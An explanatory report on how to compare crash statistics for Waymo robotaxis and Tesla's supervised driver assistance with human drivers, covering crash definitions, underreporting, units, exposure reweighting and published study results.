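# Robotaxis in mapped areas and supervised driver assistance on most roads: what safety comparisons can and cannot show

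## Two kinds of automated driving and four questions to ask of them

Automated driving uses sensors and software to do some or all of the work of driving a road vehicle. Two forms are in everyday commercial use. A robotaxi carries passengers with nobody at the wheel, inside an area and under conditions its operator chose beforehand. A driver-assist system steers, brakes and accelerates on most kinds of road while a human driver watches and stays ready to take over. Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent company Alphabet, runs the largest robotaxi service in the United States. Tesla sells the best-known driver-assist system, Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD (Supervised).

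Both companies publish figures in which their cars crash much less often than people do. Whether the two sets of figures are comparable depends on what each one counts, which in turn depends on who does what during a trip.

### One trip of each kind

A passenger in Phoenix opens Waymo's app and enters a destination. If either end of the trip lies outside the service area, or Waymo has suspended rides because of a storm, the app offers no car. Otherwise an empty car pulls up. Software drives it, comparing what the car's cameras, radar and lidar (laser range sensors) detect with a detailed map that Waymo made in advance. The passenger has no driving duties and may sleep.

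Sometimes the software cannot handle a situation, such as a junction half closed by fire engines. The car slows or stops, and the software can send a query to a worker at a remote centre, who looks at the camera images and answers or suggests a way round. The worker only advises, while the software continues to steer and brake. If the car still cannot proceed, Waymo sends someone to fetch it.

The owner of a Tesla with FSD (Supervised) sits in the driver's seat, enters a destination and chooses whether to switch the system on. Using images from eight cameras, a computer in the car keeps the lane, changes lanes, takes exits and turns at junctions. The owner must watch the road throughout. Tesla's *Article 39*, a dossier supporting its request for European approval, describes a monitoring system that checks where the driver is looking and whether there is any force on the steering wheel, and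 issues increasingly urgent warnings. If the driver stays inattentive, a "Take Over Immediately" sequence begins, and then the car slows to a stop.

No remote worker is available to help when this software misjudges something, so the driver takes over by braking or steering. Drivers often take over early because they feel uneasy, and afterwards nobody can say for certain what the software would have done.

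The two systems also differ in who can keep them off a road. A Tesla driver can leave the system off at an awkward junction or in heavy rain and switch it on again a minute later. Waymo decides for its whole fleet, and a regulator can overrule it. In November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred driverless Waymo cars from every freeway in the state (Popa, 2026, *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions*). On 5 November, three of the cars had driven into a construction closure on US 101, and a day later another tried to pass police cars that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280. Waymo then stopped freeway rides in all its markets, a step it called temporary (AFP, 2026, *Waymo pulls self-driving cars from US freeways after California ban*).

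A system's operational design domain, or operating domain for short, is the set of roads, places, speeds, weather and hours in which it is designed to run. Waymo's has both grown and shrunk. The company began offering freeway rides to the public in November 2025, suspended them in May 2026 after its cars entered work zones, recalled the software on 3,871 vehicles, resumed freeway rides in late July, and suspended them again in November. It kept offering rides on city streets throughout.

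Waymo opens new territory in stages. According to AFP's *US robotaxi firm Waymo plans to launch in Germany* (2026), the company plans to start in a German city by mapping the streets and running test drives with specialist drivers at the wheel. In Dallas, it took riders from a waiting list for about six months before letting anyone hail a car. The August post in Waymo's *From the road* (2026) describes driverless testing as the last step before passengers may ride on freeways.

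### What the levels mean

SAE International, an engineering standards body, sorts driving automation into levels from 0 to 5, and two of them matter here. FSD (Supervised) is a Level 2 system: it can steer and control speed together, but the human must watch the road the whole time and remains responsible for responding to what happens on it. Waymo's cars are Level 4: within their operating domain they do all of the driving, including getting to a safe stop when something goes wrong, and no human has to supervise. (Level 3, which is very rare, lets the person in the driver's seat look away under stated conditions but requires them to take over on request.)

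The SAE level numbers indicate who is responsible for what, which the manufacturer decides when it designs the product. SAE writes in its standard, in a passage that Tesla quotes, that the levels "do not specify or imply hierarchy in terms of relative merit". A Level 2 system may handle more kinds of road than a Level 4 system drives on. Tesla has an interest in stressing this, since it sells a Level 2 product that it regards as very capable, but its reading is correct. A driver-assistance system also remains Level 2 however good its record, even if it handles a whole city without a takeover.

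### The systems and where they run

Waymo operates in 15 US cities, with 15 more "up next" and plans for London and Tokyo (Hong, 2026, *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion*). It provides more than half a million passenger trips a week on city streets. In late October it added nearly 250 square miles across five areas in one week (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*). The company does not say how many cars it has in each place, but Bloomberg estimated in September that it had more than 1,200 over some 330 square miles around San Francisco and only dozens over about 60 square miles in Denver (cited in Herger, 2026, *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?*).

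Waymo's published safety data include 271.3 million rider-only miles through June 2026, almost nine-tenths of them in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area and Los Angeles. "Rider-only" means that no human driver is in the car, so the total also includes miles driven with no passenger. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, found in state data that nearly half of Waymo's miles in California carry no passenger.

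Zoox, which Amazon owns, runs purpose-built robotaxis without steering wheels. It opened its service to the public in Las Vegas in September 2025 and in parts of San Francisco two months later. The company does not publish its driverless mileage, so outsiders cannot calculate how often its cars crash per mile.

Tesla also runs its own robotaxi service, which is distinct from the system it sells to car owners. The service had driven more than one million miles without a supervisor in the car by 3 September 2026, up from 380,000 in late July, according to *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million* (James, 2026). On the same day, Tesla put its purpose-built robotaxi, the Cybercab, into service in Austin. The total was close to two million miles by the end of September, according to Tesla's quarterly results as cited in *特斯拉加速切割“旧故事”，马斯克回应“FSD入华* (苏, 2026), which is less than a hundredth of Waymo's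 distance.

FSD (Supervised) is used on a much larger scale. It had 1.74 million active subscriptions at the end of September, and more than three-quarters of new Teslas delivered in North America came with one. Owners can use it in the United States, Canada, Mexico, Australia, New Zealand, South Korea and nine European Union countries. Some cars in China have it, though Tesla's executives said in October that they were still working for approval. Tesla reports 6.5 billion engaged miles (miles driven with the system on) worldwide, about 24 times Waymo's rider-only total.

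The other widely sold driver-assist systems in the United States are General Motors' Super Cruise and Ford's BlueCruise, both Level 2. They let drivers take their hands off the wheel on routes the manufacturers have mapped, most of them highways, but drivers must keep watching the road. General Motors said in October 2025 that its network covered about 600,000 miles of road in North America, and Ford gives a figure of about 130,000 miles for BlueCruise. Supervised systems, like robotaxis, can therefore be limited to mapped areas.

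### A machine, or a machine and its supervisor

A robotaxi's crash record measures how the automated system drives on its own. If the software misjudges a gap and other road users cannot avoid the collision, the record includes it. A driver-assist crash record measures the system and its supervising driver together, so it leaves out errors the driver caught in time and includes crashes a more alert driver would have prevented.

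Suppose system A's software makes an error once every 10,000 miles that would cause a crash if the driver didn't catch it, and drivers catch 99 of every 100 such errors. Cars using system A then crash once per million miles. Suppose system B's software makes such an error only once per million miles, but its drivers have grown so used to uneventful trips that they catch none. Cars using system B also crash once per million miles, although A's software errs 100 times as often. Without drivers, A would crash 100 times per million miles, while B would still crash once.

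Tesla lists the driver's ability to take over among the reasons for the low collision rates of FSD (Supervised), and says that judging the system on its manoeuvres alone mischaracterises it. That is a fair description of the product, which Tesla sells with a supervisor as part of the design. But it also means that the low rates cannot show how safe the software is without a supervisor.

A human supervisor does not always make driving safer. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, warns in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that the monotony of supervising wears down attention and that many drivers trust the technology too much. Experiments are needed to measure how well people supervise, and the results may differ from one system to the next.

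A robotaxi record also depends on how the operator runs the service. Remote workers guide the software in some situations, and managers keep the cars off roads and out of weather they consider unsuitable. But the passenger does none of the driving, and remote help is part of the service on every trip.

### Rates, ratios and intervals

According to Waymo's explanation, comparing two crash records takes four counts: crashes and miles for the automated system, and crashes and miles for whatever it is compared with. The miles are the exposure, the amount of driving over which crashes could have happened. Dividing crashes by exposure gives a crash rate, here the number of vehicles involved in crashes of a stated severity per million miles. The severity has to be stated because crashes that only scrape a bumper are far more common than crashes that deploy an airbag.

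The human benchmark is the human-driver rate chosen for the comparison. A rate ratio is one rate divided by another, so a ratio of 1 means no difference. If a fleet has 50 crashes in 50 million miles, its rate is 1 per million miles. Against a benchmark of 4 per million miles, the rate ratio is 0.25, or 75% fewer crashes per mile.

Crashes are rare and partly a matter of luck, so the same fleet driving the same distance again could have a different number. A 95% confidence interval is a range around the estimate that allows for this. The method for calculating it, repeated many times, produces a range that contains the true value 95 times in 100. With 50 crashes in 50 million miles, the estimated rate is 1 per million miles and the interval runs from about 0.74 to 1.32. With 2 crashes in 2 million miles, the estimated rate is the same, but the interval runs from about 0.12 to 3.6. When the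 interval around a rate ratio includes 1, the data do not show which of the two rates is lower.

Tesla's robotaxis are in roughly this position. Waymo puts the human rate of crashes with serious or fatal injuries in its cities at 0.21 per million miles. At that rate, human drivers would have about a two-in-three chance of covering two million miles without such a crash, so a clean record over that distance would be only weak evidence that the robotaxis are safer.

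Driving more miles reduces only the uncertainty due to chance. Over 6.5 billion miles the interval becomes very narrow, but if drivers tend to switch the system off when the driving gets hard, the result is a precise estimate of the wrong quantity. Tesla acknowledges that its fleet-wide comparisons do not control for traffic density, weather, time of day or the complexity of the situation, any of which may affect when drivers use the system.

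### Four questions

People who argue about whether automated cars are safe are often answering different questions.

1. Does the system crash less than people do where it runs? A city deciding whether to admit a robotaxi service would ask this. Answering it takes the system's crashes and miles and a human benchmark for the same places. IIHS did the exercise for Waymo in four cities and found 68% fewer crashes of the kind people report to the police.

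2. Does switching it on lower the risk for the same driver, car and road? This is what the buyer of a driver-assist system wants to know, and a favourable comparison with the average motorist does not answer it. Careful people in new cars would crash less than average with the system off. The cleanest test would switch the system on and off at random. Tesla describes its own fleet-wide figures as observational associations and not as the result of such an experiment.

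3. Which of the two would crash less on the same roads? Suppose a robotaxi has a rate ratio of 0.2 against all drivers on a city's streets, and a driver-assist system has a ratio of 0.4 against the same make of car driven by hand, on highways and streets together. The smaller number does not make the robotaxi safer, because the two ratios have different human drivers and different roads underneath them.

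4. How would either do in conditions it has not met, or without its supervisor? Waymo's human benchmarks leave out freeways, so its results on city streets give no direct measure of how its cars would behave in a freeway work zone. For driver-assist systems the matter has a date attached. Tesla's executives expect to open FSD without supervision to some customers around the middle of 2027, according to 郭 (2026), in *特斯拉利润暴跌4成！马斯克也坐不住了，连放七大招*. On that day the supervisor, who has had a hand in all 6.5 billion of those miles, leaves the system.

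## Putting crashes and miles on a common scale

Robotaxi operators record nearly every contact their cars make, but no such record exists for human drivers because police and insurers hear about only some crashes. Miles are also hard to match. Governments estimate how far people drive in a whole county or country, while an automated system drives on a different mix of roads and at different hours. Comparing crash rates is fair only if both rates use the same definition of a crash and the same mix of miles.

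### What counts as a crash

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety agency, uses the broadest definition of a crash. Under its Standing General Order of 2021, as Waymo describes it, operators of driverless cars must report any physical contact that causes, or allegedly causes, property damage, injury or death. These federal crash reports include scrapes that a human driver might never report. In 41% of Waymo's reported collisions, excluding those with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, the impact changed each vehicle's speed by less than 1 mph.

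Police databases contain far fewer minor crashes than the federal reports do. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, used a language model to read the narratives of 2,450 crashes from the federal reports and classify which ones a reasonable person would have reported to the police. The model marked 19% as reportable and another 6% as possibly reportable. Jang treats these shares as lower bounds because the companies write the narratives and often leave out details. In 46% of the crashes whose forms named a police agency, the narrative didn't mention the police and the model classified the crash as not reportable.

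The definition of a crash can change a human crash rate by a factor of ten. Cruise, General Motors' former robotaxi company, used 5.6 million miles of fleet data for its *human ridehail crash rate benchmark*, which found that human ride-hail drivers in San Francisco had 64.9 crashes per million miles. *Dynamic Benchmarks* (Chen, Scanlon and colleagues, 2024) puts the police-reported rate for passenger vehicles on the city's surface streets (all roads except freeways) at 5.86 per million miles. Ride-hail drivers differ from other motorists, but most of the gap probably comes from what each source counts as a crash. Comparing a robotaxi's federal reports with police-reported human crashes would therefore make a robotaxi that crashed as often as an ordinary driver look alarmingly unsafe.

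Researchers therefore prefer crashes that both sides are likely to record. The table lists the crash definitions they use. The police-reported rates are county averages from Chen and colleagues, and the last four rates are Waymo's human benchmarks for its five main areas combined.

| Definition | Human rate per million miles | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Any contact | No reliable figure | People seldom report scrapes |
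| Police-reported | 5.86 in San Francisco, 4.31 in the Phoenix area | Reporting habits differ between people and operators |
| Injury to anyone | 3.77 | Many minor injuries go unreported |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 1.61 | No estimate of underreporting |
| Airbag deployed in the car itself | 1.06 | Omits most harm to people outside the car |
| Serious injury or death | 0.21 | Few events, so chance weighs heavily |

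An injury count depends partly on how many people are in the cars, and robotaxis often travel empty. Jang looked at 167 driverless crashes that caused an injury, a tow or an airbag deployment. Someone was hurt in 44% of the crashes where the robotaxi had a passenger and 14% of those where it was empty, compared with 66% of comparable crashes of human-driven cars. Jang attributes about 42% of the difference in severity to empty cars. Counting airbag deployments avoids this problem because, as Waymo points out, its cars' airbags deploy whether or not anyone is aboard.

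Some studies instead count crashes in which a vehicle had to be towed. This is a poor measure of severity for robotaxis, because a minor impact can disable a sensor and leave the car unable to drive itself. Jang found 791 crashes in which only the automated vehicle was towed and 159 in which the other vehicle was. When any tow made a crash count as severe, reversing collisions were ten times as large a share of robotaxi crashes as of human-driven crashes. No reversing collisions remained when a crash counted only if the other vehicle was towed.

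Tesla also uses tow-away crashes when it compares its driver assistance with the US average. The US figure comes from a federal sample of police-reported crashes in which at least one passenger vehicle needed towing. Tesla considers these crashes the closest match to what it calls major collisions in its own fleet. It rejected a broader federal sample because about 72% of the crashes in it involved only property damage. The match is approximate because Tesla detects its own cars' collisions by telemetry and takes everyone else's from police reports.

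### Crashes nobody reports

NHTSA estimates that about 60% of property-damage crashes and 32% of injury crashes go unreported to police. The usual correction is to divide the police count by the share of crashes reported. For example, 100 injury crashes in police records would give an estimated total of about 147 (100 ÷ 0.68).

Waymo's benchmark for injury crashes includes the 32% correction, which raises the human rate by nearly half. With the correction, Waymo's cars have 82% fewer injury crashes than the benchmark. Without it, the reduction would be about 74%.

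The correction for property-damage crashes is much larger and less certain. If 60% of these crashes go unreported, the police count has to be multiplied by 2.5. Waymo's page also gives the unreported share as 69.7%, which would mean multiplying by 3.3. Using the higher estimate instead of the lower one raises the human crash rate by about a third, which is a good reason to give little weight to comparisons of minor crashes.

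Even the correction for unreported injury crashes is rough. NHTSA derived it from police reports, insurance data and a national telephone survey, so it has no simple confidence interval, and reporting habits may differ between cities. Nobody has an equivalent estimate for airbag crashes, so Waymo leaves those uncorrected. If some airbag crashes go unreported, the human crash rate is too low and the comparison understates the robotaxis' advantage. Tesla lists unreported crashes among the limitations of its US average, but the calculation it describes does not correct for them.

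Researchers can also discard the robotaxi crashes that a human driver would not have reported. In an early study of Google's cars, Teoh and Kidd of IIHS read the account of each crash and judged whether the damage passed the legal threshold for reporting and whether anyone would have called the police. In *RAVE checklist*, a set of recommendations for such studies, Scanlon, Teoh and colleagues (2025) describe both approaches and commend a Waymo study that gave its injury result with and without the correction, so that readers could see how much the correction changed the result.

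### Crashes and crashed vehicles

US police recorded 5.93 million crashes in 2022, involving 10.53 million vehicles, according to *Benchmarks for Retrospective Automated Driving System Crash Rate Analysis* (2023). Americans drove about 3.2 trillion miles that year. That works out to 1.9 crashes per million miles, or 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles, and only the second rate is comparable with a robotaxi fleet's.

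Suppose two people each drive 100 miles and then collide with each other. Together they have had one crash in 200 miles, or 0.5 crashes per 100 miles. Now suppose a robotaxi drives 100 miles and collides with someone else's car. Its operator counts one crash in 100 miles, because the fleet's total doesn't include the other car's miles. The robotaxi appears to crash twice as often as the two people, although each of them also had one crash in 100 miles. Counting the people's crashed vehicles instead of their crashes corrects this, because two crashed vehicles in 200 miles is the same rate as the robotaxi's.

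Comparing a fleet's crashed vehicles per mile with human drivers' crashes per mile can reverse a result. A fleet with 2.5 crashed vehicles per million miles looks about 32% worse than human drivers when compared with their 1.9 crashes per million miles, but is about 24% better when compared with their 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues) describes published studies that made this error with ready-made national statistics. Other studies compared a fleet's crashes with the number of people killed per mile, which also mixes units. Tesla avoids the first error by counting the vehicles involved in crashes.

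Matching the units also means removing some robotaxi crashes. Police databases do not list vehicles that made no contact in a crash, and they treat a parked car as a fixed object. Waymo therefore leaves out crashes in which its car made no contact or was in a valid parking space, even when it had to report them to NHTSA.

### Crashes per mile and miles per crash

Some companies invert the crash rate and publish the average distance between crashes. Tesla calculates its US average this way, dividing miles by the number of vehicles involved in crashes. The two forms contain the same information, but differences between distances are misleading.

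Scanlon and colleagues give an example of two systems that each drive 250,000 more miles per crash than their human benchmark. The first drives 1,000,000 miles per crash against a benchmark of 750,000, and the second drives 500,000 against a benchmark of 250,000. Over 3 million miles, the first would have 3 crashes where people would have 4, and the second would have 6 where people would have 12. The same gain in miles per crash therefore prevents one crash in the first case and six in the second.

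Miles per gallon misleads in the same way, since going from 10 to 20 saves far more fuel over the same distance than going from 30 to 40. Crash rates are also easier to combine than distances between crashes, which cannot simply be added. A fleet with 0.2 serious crashes and 1.3 lesser ones per million miles has 1.5 crashes per million miles in total.

### The same kinds of miles

The federal crash reports don't include mileage, so calculating a crash rate requires mileage from the operator. According to Scanlon and colleagues, Waymo was the only robotaxi company that had published its mileage in enough detail for a statistical comparison by the end of 2025. Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation*, warn against ranking systems by raw incident counts, which grow with fleet size regardless of how well the vehicles drive.

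The total is not enough, because some miles are more dangerous than others. Suppose, as an invented example, that people crash 0.2 times per million miles on highways and 0.8 times on streets. People do 45% of their driving on highways, so their overall rate is 0.45 × 0.2 + 0.55 × 0.8, or 0.53. Suppose also that a driver-assist system has no effect on safety, but its owners use it mainly on long trips, so 80% of its miles are on highways. Its rate is 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8, or 0.32. The system looks 40% safer than people, although it has the same crash rate as they do on each kind of road.

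Standardisation removes this error. It asks how many crashes human drivers would have had if they had driven the system's miles:

*Expected crashes = Σ (human crash rate on a road type × the system's miles on that road type)*

Σ means summing over all road types. Suppose the system has driven 100 million miles, 80 million on highways and 20 million on streets. Human drivers would have had 16 crashes on each road type over the same miles, or 32 in total. The system also had 32 crashes, so the rate ratio is 1 and its apparent advantage disappears.

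The same error makes a robotaxi that stays on city streets look worse than it is. If it also had no effect on safety, it would crash 0.8 times per million miles and look 51% more dangerous than the average human driver. Comparing both systems with a single national average would therefore make the driver-assist system look much safer than the robotaxi, even though each would be as safe as a human driver on the same roads.

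Corrections of this size also occur with real data. In *Normalizing Crash Risk of Partially Automated Vehicles under Sparse Data*, adjusting for freeway driving shrank the claimed reduction in crashes from 43% to 10% for cars with a more automated system compared with cars with a less automated one.

Standardisation requires human crashes and human miles for each type of road, and these are often missing. Tesla says the federal sources it uses don't separate highways from other roads in the same way it does. It therefore multiplies the US average crash rate by the ratio of highway to overall crash rates among manually driven Teslas. The resulting US highway figure will be wrong if that ratio is different for other people in other cars. Tesla estimates the rate of minor collisions in a similar way.

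Waymo's published comparison avoids this problem by leaving out freeways. *From Stoplights to On-Ramps* (Scanlon, McMurry and colleagues, 2025) has since provided separate human benchmarks for freeways and surface streets in several urban areas, to prepare for robotaxis that use both.

### Reweighting by map cell

Road type is a crude division, since a quiet residential street and a busy downtown junction both count as streets. Chen and colleagues, all Waymo employees, applied the same formula to small areas of the map instead of road types. They divided the counties containing San Francisco, Phoenix and Los Angeles into cells averaging 1.27 square kilometres (about half a square mile).

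They then placed each police-reported crash from 2022 in its cell, counting only passenger vehicles on surface streets, and used federal traffic estimates to calculate how far people drove there. They divided crashes by miles to get a human crash rate for each cell, then averaged these rates, weighting each cell by its share of Waymo's 21.9 million rider-only miles. The result estimates how often human drivers would have crashed if they had spread their driving across the map as Waymo did.

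The next table gives the factor by which reweighting changed the human benchmark.

| Crash definition | San Francisco | Phoenix | Los Angeles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Police-reported | 1.38 | 1.14 | 1.21 |
| Any injury | 1.38 | 1.19 | 1.34 |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 1.32 | 1.12 | 1.24 |
| Serious injury or death | 1.47 | 1.20 | 0.99 |

Most of the factors are above 1 because Waymo's cars spent more time in places where people crash often, such as busy commercial districts. In San Francisco, the police-reported benchmark rose from 5.86 to 8.08 per million miles. A fleet with a rate of 4 per million miles would be 32% below the lower benchmark and 50% below the higher one.

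The correction initially worked against Waymo in San Francisco. Most of its first 100,000 rider-only miles there were in the Sunset, in the city's south-west, where people crash less than average. The factor was then below 1, so a citywide benchmark would have overstated the cars' safety relative to human drivers. It rose above 1 as the service spread to the north-east. In the Phoenix area, the factor was 1.01 for an early fleet confined to the suburb of Chandler and 1.14 for the later fleet, which also served downtown. A robotaxi company that starts in areas with fewer crashes therefore needs a new benchmark as it expands.

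Reweighting by cell corrects for where the cars drive but only partly for how difficult the driving is, because each cell still mixes large and small roads and the federal traffic data lack detail on local streets. Chen and colleagues note that coarse cells tend to move the result towards the unadjusted benchmark.

Waymo's published benchmarks also don't adjust for the hour of day, which probably makes their human crash rate slightly too low. Federal traffic figures are annual averages, so Chen and colleagues could test the effect of the hour only in San Francisco, using local data from 2016. Waymo did 40.5% of its driving there between 6:30 p.m. and 3 a.m. People did 24.1% of theirs in those hours, and their police-reported crash rate was about 25% above average. Adjusting for the hour alone raised the human benchmark by 7% for police-reported crashes and by 16% for airbag crashes. The data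 did not allow a joint adjustment for place and hour.

The lack of a weather adjustment may instead favor Waymo, whose cars stop running in heavy fog, heavy rain or blowing sand while people keep driving and crashing. Chen and colleagues considered such weather rare in the three areas and had no figures for how far people drive in it. Snow has little effect on the published comparison because Waymo's five main areas get little of it, but it will matter for cities such as Denver.

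Reweighting also does not separate one type of driver from another. The benchmark for a cell includes everyone who drives there, including people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at a phone. Waymo argues that this benchmark measures the effect of its cars on traffic as it is today, and says that nobody knows how many miles impaired people drive in each city. The benchmark is reasonable for a city deciding whether to admit robotaxis, but a sober and careful person who wants to know whether a robotaxi drives better than they do needs one with a lower crash rate. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues cite one attempt, in which Goodall used recordings of everyday driving to estimate the crash rate of a driver who is sober, rested, attentive and cautious.

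Waymo benefits from a higher human benchmark, and reweighting usually raises it. But the human crash and traffic data are public, and Waymo publishes its miles by cell, so outside researchers can repeat the calculation.

### A checklist for comparisons

Each of these choices can change a result, and few readers can check them all. In January 2024, researchers from universities, insurers and automated-vehicle companies met in Washington to agree on good practice. Some of them later wrote the Retrospective Automated Vehicle Evaluation (RAVE) checklist. It is meant to improve new studies and help readers judge them, according to IIHS's *Researchers collaborate on best practices for automation research* (2024).

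The checklist has fifteen recommendations covering the quality of data and methods, openness about both, and the interpretation of results. Scanlon and colleagues divide the detailed items into "required" and "recommended". A study must address differences in how the two sides report crashes, use the same units for both, and state whether a human was supervising the cars. If some bias is likely to remain, researchers should test how much it matters or choose the method that makes the automated system look less safe. A Waymo study took the second approach by counting a crash as police-reported whenever the federal form marked police involvement as "yes" or "unknown".

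Minor crash rates also may not reliably predict severe crash rates, since minor and severe crashes often have different causes. A system that halves minor crashes may prevent more or less than half of deaths.

The checklist recommends adjusting for differences in exposure but does not require it. This is odd because the mix of roads alone can make a system with no safety benefit look 40% safer, although the required items on reducing bias and discussing limitations partly address the problem. Seven of the fifteen authors worked for companies developing automated vehicles, including four at Waymo, and two others worked for IIHS. Waymo has assessed its own research against the checklist. An international standard that draws on the checklist is at an early stage of development.

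The recommendations apply to Level 4 vehicles that companies run as fleets. Scanlon and colleagues exclude systems that rely on a person in the car, such as FSD (Supervised), because intermittent use and takeovers complicate the comparison.

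## Robotaxi crash and insurance records against human drivers

Waymo is the only robotaxi operator that publishes enough mileage data for outsiders to calculate a reliable crash rate, so most of the evidence on robotaxi safety concerns its cars. Waymo's own researchers, IIHS and the reinsurance company Swiss Re have compared those cars with human drivers. All three found fewer crashes or claims per mile, but the reductions ranged from 35% for police-reportable crashes in San Francisco to 95% for serious injuries across all Waymo's main areas. Most of that range comes from differences in which crashes each group counted and which human drivers it used for comparison.

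### Injury crashes over 271 million miles

Waymo updates its public web page, the Safety Impact Data Hub, as NHTSA releases new federal crash reports. The current version came out in September 2026, according to Carscoops' *Waymo Says Its Cars Are Involved In 95% Fewer Serious Crashes* (2026), and covers 271.3 million rider-only miles through June. Waymo counts crashes regardless of who was at fault and compares them with its reweighted human benchmark for surface streets.

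Waymo had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the human benchmark of 3.77. The reduction was also 82% for crashes in which an airbag deployed in any vehicle. It was 95% for crashes in which the robotaxi's own airbags deployed (0.05 against 1.06) and for crashes with a serious or fatal injury (0.01 against 0.21). Waymo had about 183 injury crashes where human drivers would have had about 1,024, and three serious crashes where human drivers would have had 58.

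Because the count is only three crashes, its 95% interval is wide, from 0.6 to 8.8, and the true reduction is probably between 85% and 99%. When a federal report includes an alleged serious or fatal injury, Waymo requests the police report and counts the crash if an officer recorded someone as incapacitated or killed. If the police report hasn't arrived by publication, Waymo marks the crash as unknown, so the count could later rise to four or five. Even with six crashes, the reduction would be about 90%.

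The reported reduction in serious-injury crashes has grown with mileage, from 92% over 170 million miles in March (Waymo, 2026) to 94% over 220 million in June (Waymo, 2026). If the human rate was about 0.21 per million miles throughout, both percentages also imply about three crashes. The fleet apparently had no additional serious-injury crashes in its latest 100 million miles, while human drivers would have had about 21 over the same distance. The reduction in injury crashes stayed at 82% in all three releases.

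The results by city show how much depends on the human side of the comparison.

| Area | Miles (millions) | Injury crashes per million miles, Waymo | Human benchmark | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 0.56 | 1.95 | 71% |
| San Francisco | 82.4 | 0.67 | 6.71 | 90% |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.86 | 2.49 | 65% |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0.52 | 3.25 | 84% |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.81 | 6.44 | 87% |

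Waymo's rate varies little, from 0.52 to 0.86, while the recorded human rate more than triples from Phoenix to San Francisco. Waymo's advantage is larger in San Francisco mainly because the recorded human rate is higher there.

Waymo had no serious-injury crashes in Los Angeles, Austin or Atlanta. The Los Angeles record is strong evidence that its cars have fewer such crashes than human drivers, who would have had about ten over the same distance. The Atlanta record is weaker evidence, because human drivers would have had only about two, and a fleet no safer than they are would have about a one-in-seven chance of having none.

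The method comes from papers by Waymo's safety researchers. The most recent, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type* (2025), by Kusano, Scanlon, Chen and colleagues, covers 56.7 million miles and appeared in the peer-reviewed journal *Traffic Injury Prevention*. It found 85% fewer crashes with a suspected serious injury than human drivers had, as Harvey (2025) reported in *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good*. An earlier paper by the same team, covering 7.1 million miles, found 80% fewer injury crashes but only 55% fewer police-reported crashes.

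Waymo no longer shows its less favourable comparisons with human drivers on its page. In June 2025 it took down the results for police-reported crashes, though they remain in a downloadable file. Waymo (2025) explains in its release notes that California's police data systematically leave out crashes that only damage property. In September 2025 it also stopped comparing all contacts, however slight, because NHTSA had changed which minor crashes companies must report. Companies must now report a scrape costing less than $1,000 if the robotaxi hit the other vehicle, but usually not if the other vehicle hit the robotaxi. No records of human drivers' crashes follow that rule. Both reasons are sound, but readers of the page can no longer see how the cars do in ordinary collisions that injure nobody.

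### Police-reportable crashes

The IIHS study *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) left the police records of human drivers' crashes unchanged and excluded robotaxi crashes that a human driver probably would not have reported.

The researchers began with 1,692 federal reports on Level 4 cars from July 2021 to December 2024. Many were duplicates or updates, and merging them left 977 incidents. They dropped 239 that happened off public roads, had a human driving, or weren't really crashes, such as a parking gate arm coming down on a car. They dropped two more that had no usable narrative, which left 736.

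All three researchers then judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police about each crash, ignoring the car's expensive sensors and the company name on its side. They accepted an answer when two of the three agreed and discussed the rest. An airbag deployment always counted as reportable. A complaint of pain usually didn't if the person then left the scene. They answered "yes" for 80 crashes and "maybe" for 79, and counted both groups. Including the "maybe" crashes makes the robotaxis look worse.

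As a check, the researchers looked at how often the federal reports mentioned police involvement. The share was 68% for the "yes" crashes, 42% for the "maybe" crashes and 16% for the rest. The order is reassuring, but the last group is so large that the three shares add up to about 179 crashes with police involvement, against the 159 they counted. If Waymo's driverless crashes follow the same pattern, its count should be about an eighth higher.

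Of the 159 crashes, 64 involved a Waymo car with no human driver. Over 50 million miles, that is 1.28 crashes per million miles, 68% fewer than the 4.06 for human drivers in the same urban areas (interval 60% to 75%). If Waymo's count were an eighth higher, the reduction would be about 65%.

The human rate of 4.06 is an average across four areas, weighted by how far people drove in each, but Waymo's miles were distributed differently. Applying the standardisation formula to the city totals gives 192 expected crashes and a 67% reduction, so the pooling had little effect on the overall result. The results vary much more from city to city.

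| Area | Waymo crashes | Police-reportable per million miles, Waymo / human | Difference | Injury crashes per million miles, Waymo / human | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 31 | 1.10 / 4.63 | 76% fewer | 0.25 / 1.33 | 81% fewer |
| San Francisco | 25 | 1.56 / 2.40 | 35% fewer | 0.31 / 1.27 | 76% fewer |
| Los Angeles | 6 | 1.16 / 4.01 | 71% fewer | 0.39 / 1.73 | 77% fewer |
| Austin | 2 | 3.60 / 3.48 | 4% more | 0 / 1.42 | none recorded |

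The Austin figure is almost uninformative because it rests on two crashes in about half a million miles, which is compatible with any rate between 0.4 and 13 per million miles. Waymo has since driven 21 million miles in Austin, and reports on its hub 84% fewer injury crashes there than the human benchmark.

### Why San Francisco looks different

The San Francisco result is harder to explain, because 25 crashes over 16 million miles is a reasonable sample. IIHS found 35% fewer police-reportable crashes there, while Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes. In the IIHS data, the robotaxis' crash rate in San Francisco is only somewhat higher than in Phoenix or Los Angeles, but the human rate is about half what it is in those two areas.

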